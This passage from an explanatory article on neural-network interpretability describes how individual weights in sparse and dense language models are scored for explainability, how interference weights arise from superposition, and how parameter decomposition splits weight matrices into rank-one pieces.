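4. For each rule, zero the weight everywhere except where the rule holds, and measure the model's average loss. Then do the opposite, keeping the weight only where the rule does not hold.
5. Keep the rule with the best score.

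The score compares four losses. Write L₀ for the loss of the intact model, L₁ for the loss with the weight removed everywhere, L_rule for the loss with the weight restored only where the rule holds, and L_other for the loss with the weight restored only elsewhere. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_other − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight is restored only at the places the rule picks out. Inverse is the share that disappears when the weight is restored everywhere else instead. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0.

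Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.30 and removing the weight raises it to 2.34, so the damage is 0.04. Restoring the weight where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.31, leaving 0.01 of the damage, so recovery is 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.335, so inverse is 1 − 0.035/0.04 = 0.125. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.75) and 1 − inverse (0.875), so it is 0.75, exactly the pass mark.

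If the weight's effects at different positions were independent, recovery and inverse would always add up to 1. Here they add up to 0.875, which can happen in a transformer because restoring the weight at one position can alter later predictions through the attention heads.

A rule that is always true would get a perfect score, because restoring the weight everywhere repairs all the damage. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore reject any rule that holds at more than half of the positions. This limit also keeps the expected score of a random rule from exceeding 0.5. For example, a rule that picks a random 40 per cent of positions should recover about 40 per cent of the damage and leave an inverse of about 0.6, for a score of 0.4. But the limit rules out a correct explanation for any weight that matters on most of the model's text, such as the one in Llama-7B.

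### How many weights pass

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the test to four models. The two sparse models were the Python model of Gao and colleagues and a model of simple stories from Drori's post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, which questioned the circuits in such models. The two dense models were a version of the story model and Pythia-70m. The researchers sampled non-zero weights from the layers of hidden units, but not from the attention heads.

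A rule can fit the passages that inspired it and fail on others, so the researchers divided each body of text into 12 slices. They wrote and chose the rules using one slice, then tested them on a second slice and finally on the remaining ten. A weight counted as robustly interpretable only if its average score over those ten slices reached 0.75 and was clearly above the level expected of an uninterpretable weight, given how much the score varied between slices.

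| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on one new slice | Robust over ten slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for the sparse models, which matches none of these columns and may come from another version of the analysis. An earlier abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the figures for one new slice, which are 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. The robust rates are the safest to quote, because a rule can look better on a single slice than it is. In Pythia-70m, fewer than half of the weights that passed on the original text passed on one new slice, and almost none passed the robust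 test.

All of these percentages exclude the zero weights. The paper's conclusion includes them when it states that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations. That is true, but it is little evidence about the rules. In a model with 99 per cent of its weights at zero, 99 per cent of the parameters count as explained before the test begins, and a pass rate of 15 per cent among the rest adds only 0.15 percentage points.

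Weights with large effects were easier to explain. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the average loss by at least 0.0001 were robustly interpretable. When removal changed the loss by less than a millionth, the measurement was mostly noise, and a rule could score well by accident. The dense models had hardly any weights with effects of at least 0.0001, and the Pythia sample had none. Part of the gap between sparse and dense models could therefore arise because individual weights in dense models have smaller effects. However, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that weights in the sparse models were still easier to explain than dense-model weights with effects of similar size.

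Pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, with stronger language models finding more rules that worked. The order of the four models stayed the same, so the comparison between sparse and dense networks is much more reliable than any single percentage.

### Several weights, one neuron

One neuron in the Python model responds mainly to numbers, and someone who looked only at its activity would label it a digit detector. It has nine non-zero input weights, and the procedure found a separate rule for each. Some weights matter for single digits, others for two-digit or three-digit numbers, and others for number tokens in general, and together they produce the neuron's response to numbers.

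The input weights of one neuron in the sparse story model respond to several kinds of words and punctuation, though the neuron looks at first like a detector of speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Of its 86 non-zero input weights, 66 had effects too small to analyse. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sorted the other 20 into groups. Six positive weights raise the neuron's activity on speech verbs, and three negative ones lower it on verbs of thinking, such as "believed". Another negative weight matters for "would" and "could", seven respond to commas and full stops, and the last three each matter in a narrower case, such as the word "as".

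These descriptions go further than the rules alone because they also draw on the weight's sign and what is known about the neuron. For example, if a negative weight into a speech-verb neuron matters on "believed", it plausibly helps to distinguish similar verbs. The evidence varies from weight to weight. The rule for "would" and "could" failed the test, with a recovery of only 0.27 and an inverse of 0.73, so that weight's place in the scheme depends on its resemblance to its neighbours.

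Whether a weight passes also depends on what the rules can express. One weight in the Python model makes it less likely to predict a closing quotation mark while a string is still open. Whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string depends on the text before it, so the best rule that looked only at the current token scored −0.98. With only such rules, the weight would have counted as uninterpretable. When rules could also use up to eight earlier tokens, the best one scored 0.83.

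Most of the rules are simple. They typically check whether the current token is on a short list, and few depend on tokens more than two or three positions away. Such rules cannot easily capture that a phrase refers to a person, or keep track of something across a long passage. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their rates as a lower bound on how many weights have such explanations. They also stress that the rules describe when a weight is active but not what it computes, and that the new slices came from the same sources as the original text. It is unknown how well the rules would work on different text.

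The procedure also has nothing to write a rule about when a redundant connection takes over, because the loss then barely changes.

### Interference weights

A weight can have a measurable effect without serving a function. Language models appear to represent far more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is French") than they have units. In this arrangement, called superposition, each feature has its own direction in a space with fewer dimensions than features, so the directions overlap. A signal for one feature therefore leaks into others, and the leaks look like connections between features.

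Suppose a network has to compress three features into two numbers and then recover them. It does best by spreading the three feature directions evenly, 120° apart. Each feature then reaches its own output with a weight of 1 and the other two outputs with a weight of −0.5, the cosine of 120°. If only one feature is on, a ReLU at each output sets the negative values to zero, and the outputs are correct. If the first two features are on, each of their outputs is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1. Deleting the −0.5 connection from the first feature to the second output corrects that output, so the ablation improves the network.

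The connection of −0.5 is a virtual weight, the combined effect of the stored weights into and out of the two shared numbers. It is not itself stored in the network. No change to the stored weights could delete it without changing the other eight virtual weights, because the resulting table of nine weights would need three shared numbers to carry the signal, and the network has only two. We can therefore calculate the effect of ablating this virtual weight, but we can't make that edit to the network.

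In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied such leaks in networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers. They define interference in two ways. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and the value it would have if the network had room for every feature. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

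Training a second network from a different random start provided a separate check. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In this simple case, the useful weights were also larger. Olah and colleagues then built a harder version, with 128 features and 16 numbers, in which useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, as they seem to in real language models, so size alone could not separate them.

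Measuring how each virtual weight affects the loss is too slow in a large model, so the researchers tried faster substitutes, such as a weight's average contribution or how often it has any effect. They found the results promising, judging each substitute by how much of the total benefit it captured. But this comparison treated the effect on loss as the right answer, so it cannot show how good that measure is. They call the note preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all of it.

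In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model has about 331 million connections when written out as virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. In one example, the model has to predict the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE" after "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data.

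For connections that lead straight to an output token, there is an exact formula for the effect of removal. Let c be what the connection adds to the token's score, and p the probability that the intact model gives the token. Removing the connection changes the loss by

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−c)))

and by a further c if that token is in fact the next one. Take c = 2 and p = 0.01. When some other token comes next, removal lowers the loss by about 0.009. When the token does come next, removal raises the loss by about 1.99. At those values the connection pays off if the token comes next more than about once in 230 times. The connection to "utions" is positive and the token never comes next, so it can only do harm.

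The formula also shows why one weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and why it takes a lot of text to establish which effect is larger. The result depends on the text as much as on the weight, so different text could reverse it.

The same mixture can appear in the scores for raw weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rule for "as" had a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22, as expected if the weight helps where the rule holds and does some harm elsewhere. But they warn that recoveries above 1 can be numerical noise when the total effect is very small.

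Turner and colleagues used two measures. A weight's effectiveness is how far it moves the model's predictions in any direction, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when it is removed. Ranking the connections from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place. Across the model, the vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful. Among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed, so effectiveness could not be used to distinguish them.

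Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from about 3.4, but the remaining weights did not form a readable network. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4 per cent of the virtual weights would account for 90 per cent of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Measuring a connection's effect on loss can be quite a good way to identify harmful connections, given enough text, but it is much less useful for simplifying a dense network. Turner and colleagues suspect that the remedy is to describe the model in different units.

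### Taking a dense network apart differently

The search for better units has led some researchers to break up the weight matrices themselves. A small example shows why a single weight may be the wrong unit. Suppose two inputs feed two outputs through this table of weights:

| | From x₁ | From x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| To y₁ | 3 | 1 |
| To y₂ | 1 | 3 |

Suppose also that the data contain only inputs of the form (a, a) and (a, −a). The network turns (a, a) into (4a, 4a) and (a, −a) into (2a, −2a). The table is the sum of two pieces, one with a 2 in every cell and one with 1 and −1 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row. The first piece produces the entire output for (a, a) and contributes nothing for (a, −a), while the second does the reverse. Removing either piece would affect only one kind of input, but zeroing the 3 in the top row affects both, because that 3 is the sum of a 2 from the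 first piece and a 1 from the second.

Both pieces have rank one, so each computes a single combination of the inputs and passes it to the outputs in fixed proportions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses an approach called parameter decomposition to search for pieces like these in a language model. In this approach, the pieces must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and as few as possible should be necessary for any one token.

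They also set a demanding test of what "unnecessary" means. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. A piece with importance g then gets the multiplier

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. An essential piece has g = 1 and always keeps its full strength. A piece with g = 0 can have any strength, and the model's output should stay nearly the same whatever combination of strengths the unnecessary pieces have. During training, the program chooses some values of r at random and others by searching for the most damaging combination.

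This requirement handles both situations in which single ablations mislead. If two pieces cancel each other, removing either one alone does damage, so both must count as important. If two pieces can each do the same job, removing both does damage, so at least one must count as important, although the requirement does not determine which.

Allowing the supposedly irrelevant pieces to be partly switched on also rules out a kind of cheating. Someone could invent a separate piece for every training example that reproduces the model's output on it, and declare all the other pieces irrelevant there. Every output would be correct with only the tailored piece switched on, but the pieces would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. The cheat fails when the other pieces are partly switched on because they interfere.

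Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 pieces in active use, of which an average of 205 were important at any one token. The original model's loss was 2.71, compared with 2.72 with all the pieces present and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important ones, depending on the cut-off. Using only the important pieces was therefore no better than using the original model after about a tenth of its training. Some combinations of pieces judged unnecessary can also still badly damage the output. A 20-step search for such combinations produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original output, and a 160-step search produced one of 25. Bushnaq and colleagues want to improve on this but do not aim for complete resistance, since a strong enough search can exploit noise.

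Some of the pieces have recognisable roles. One pair directs attention to the most recent tokens across several attention heads. Removing one of the two sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing comparable pieces barely changed it. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited what a single piece writes, aiming to change the emoticons the model predicts. As with the doubled weights in the XOR network, changing a piece and getting the intended result is better evidence of what it computes than removing it. However, the team chose emoticons because the model seemed to have only a few pieces devoted to them.

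Parameter decomposition has mostly not shown what each part computes either. Bushnaq and colleagues draw graphs of how strongly one part influences another on a given input. As they acknowledge, the model's output can't be calculated from such a graph, because it leaves out the function that connects the two parts.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suspects that the method depends on each piece mattering for only a few tokens, and worries that the circuits most worth understanding may be active on many. The two pieces that together direct attention to recent tokens were important at 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens, which partly answers this worry. But the worry is still reasonable, because the training penalises pieces for being important often.

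### Raw weights in sparse networks

In a network trained to be sparse, the weights themselves may already be suitable units. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that using them avoids the question of whether the pieces of a learned decomposition reflect the model or the objective that produced them. Raw weights are also what an engineer would edit. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* adds that setting most weights to zero is a straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights. This holds if each neuron and channel represents one feature, but if some represent several, their connections can still mix useful signals with interference.

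No study has yet compared the two approaches directly. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that very few raw weights in dense models pass their test, which is consistent with the case for decomposition, but they did not apply the test to decomposed pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues used a different test for their pieces, in which a language model had to pick out the passage that did not belong among several on which a piece was important.

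In a network as small as the XOR example, decomposition can hide something that ablating individual weights shows, which is that h₂'s input weights matter only at (1, 1). All four input weights are 1, so they already form a single rank-one piece, which computes x₁ + x₂ and passes it to both hidden units. This piece is needed at every data point except (0, 0). Splitting it into one piece for each hidden unit would isolate the part that handles (1, 1), but h₁'s piece would be needed at three points and h₂'s at one, for a total of four instead of three. Bushnaq and colleagues penalize both how many pieces are important and how often, and both penalties are lower for the undivided piece. Their method would therefore not favor separating h₂ from h₁.
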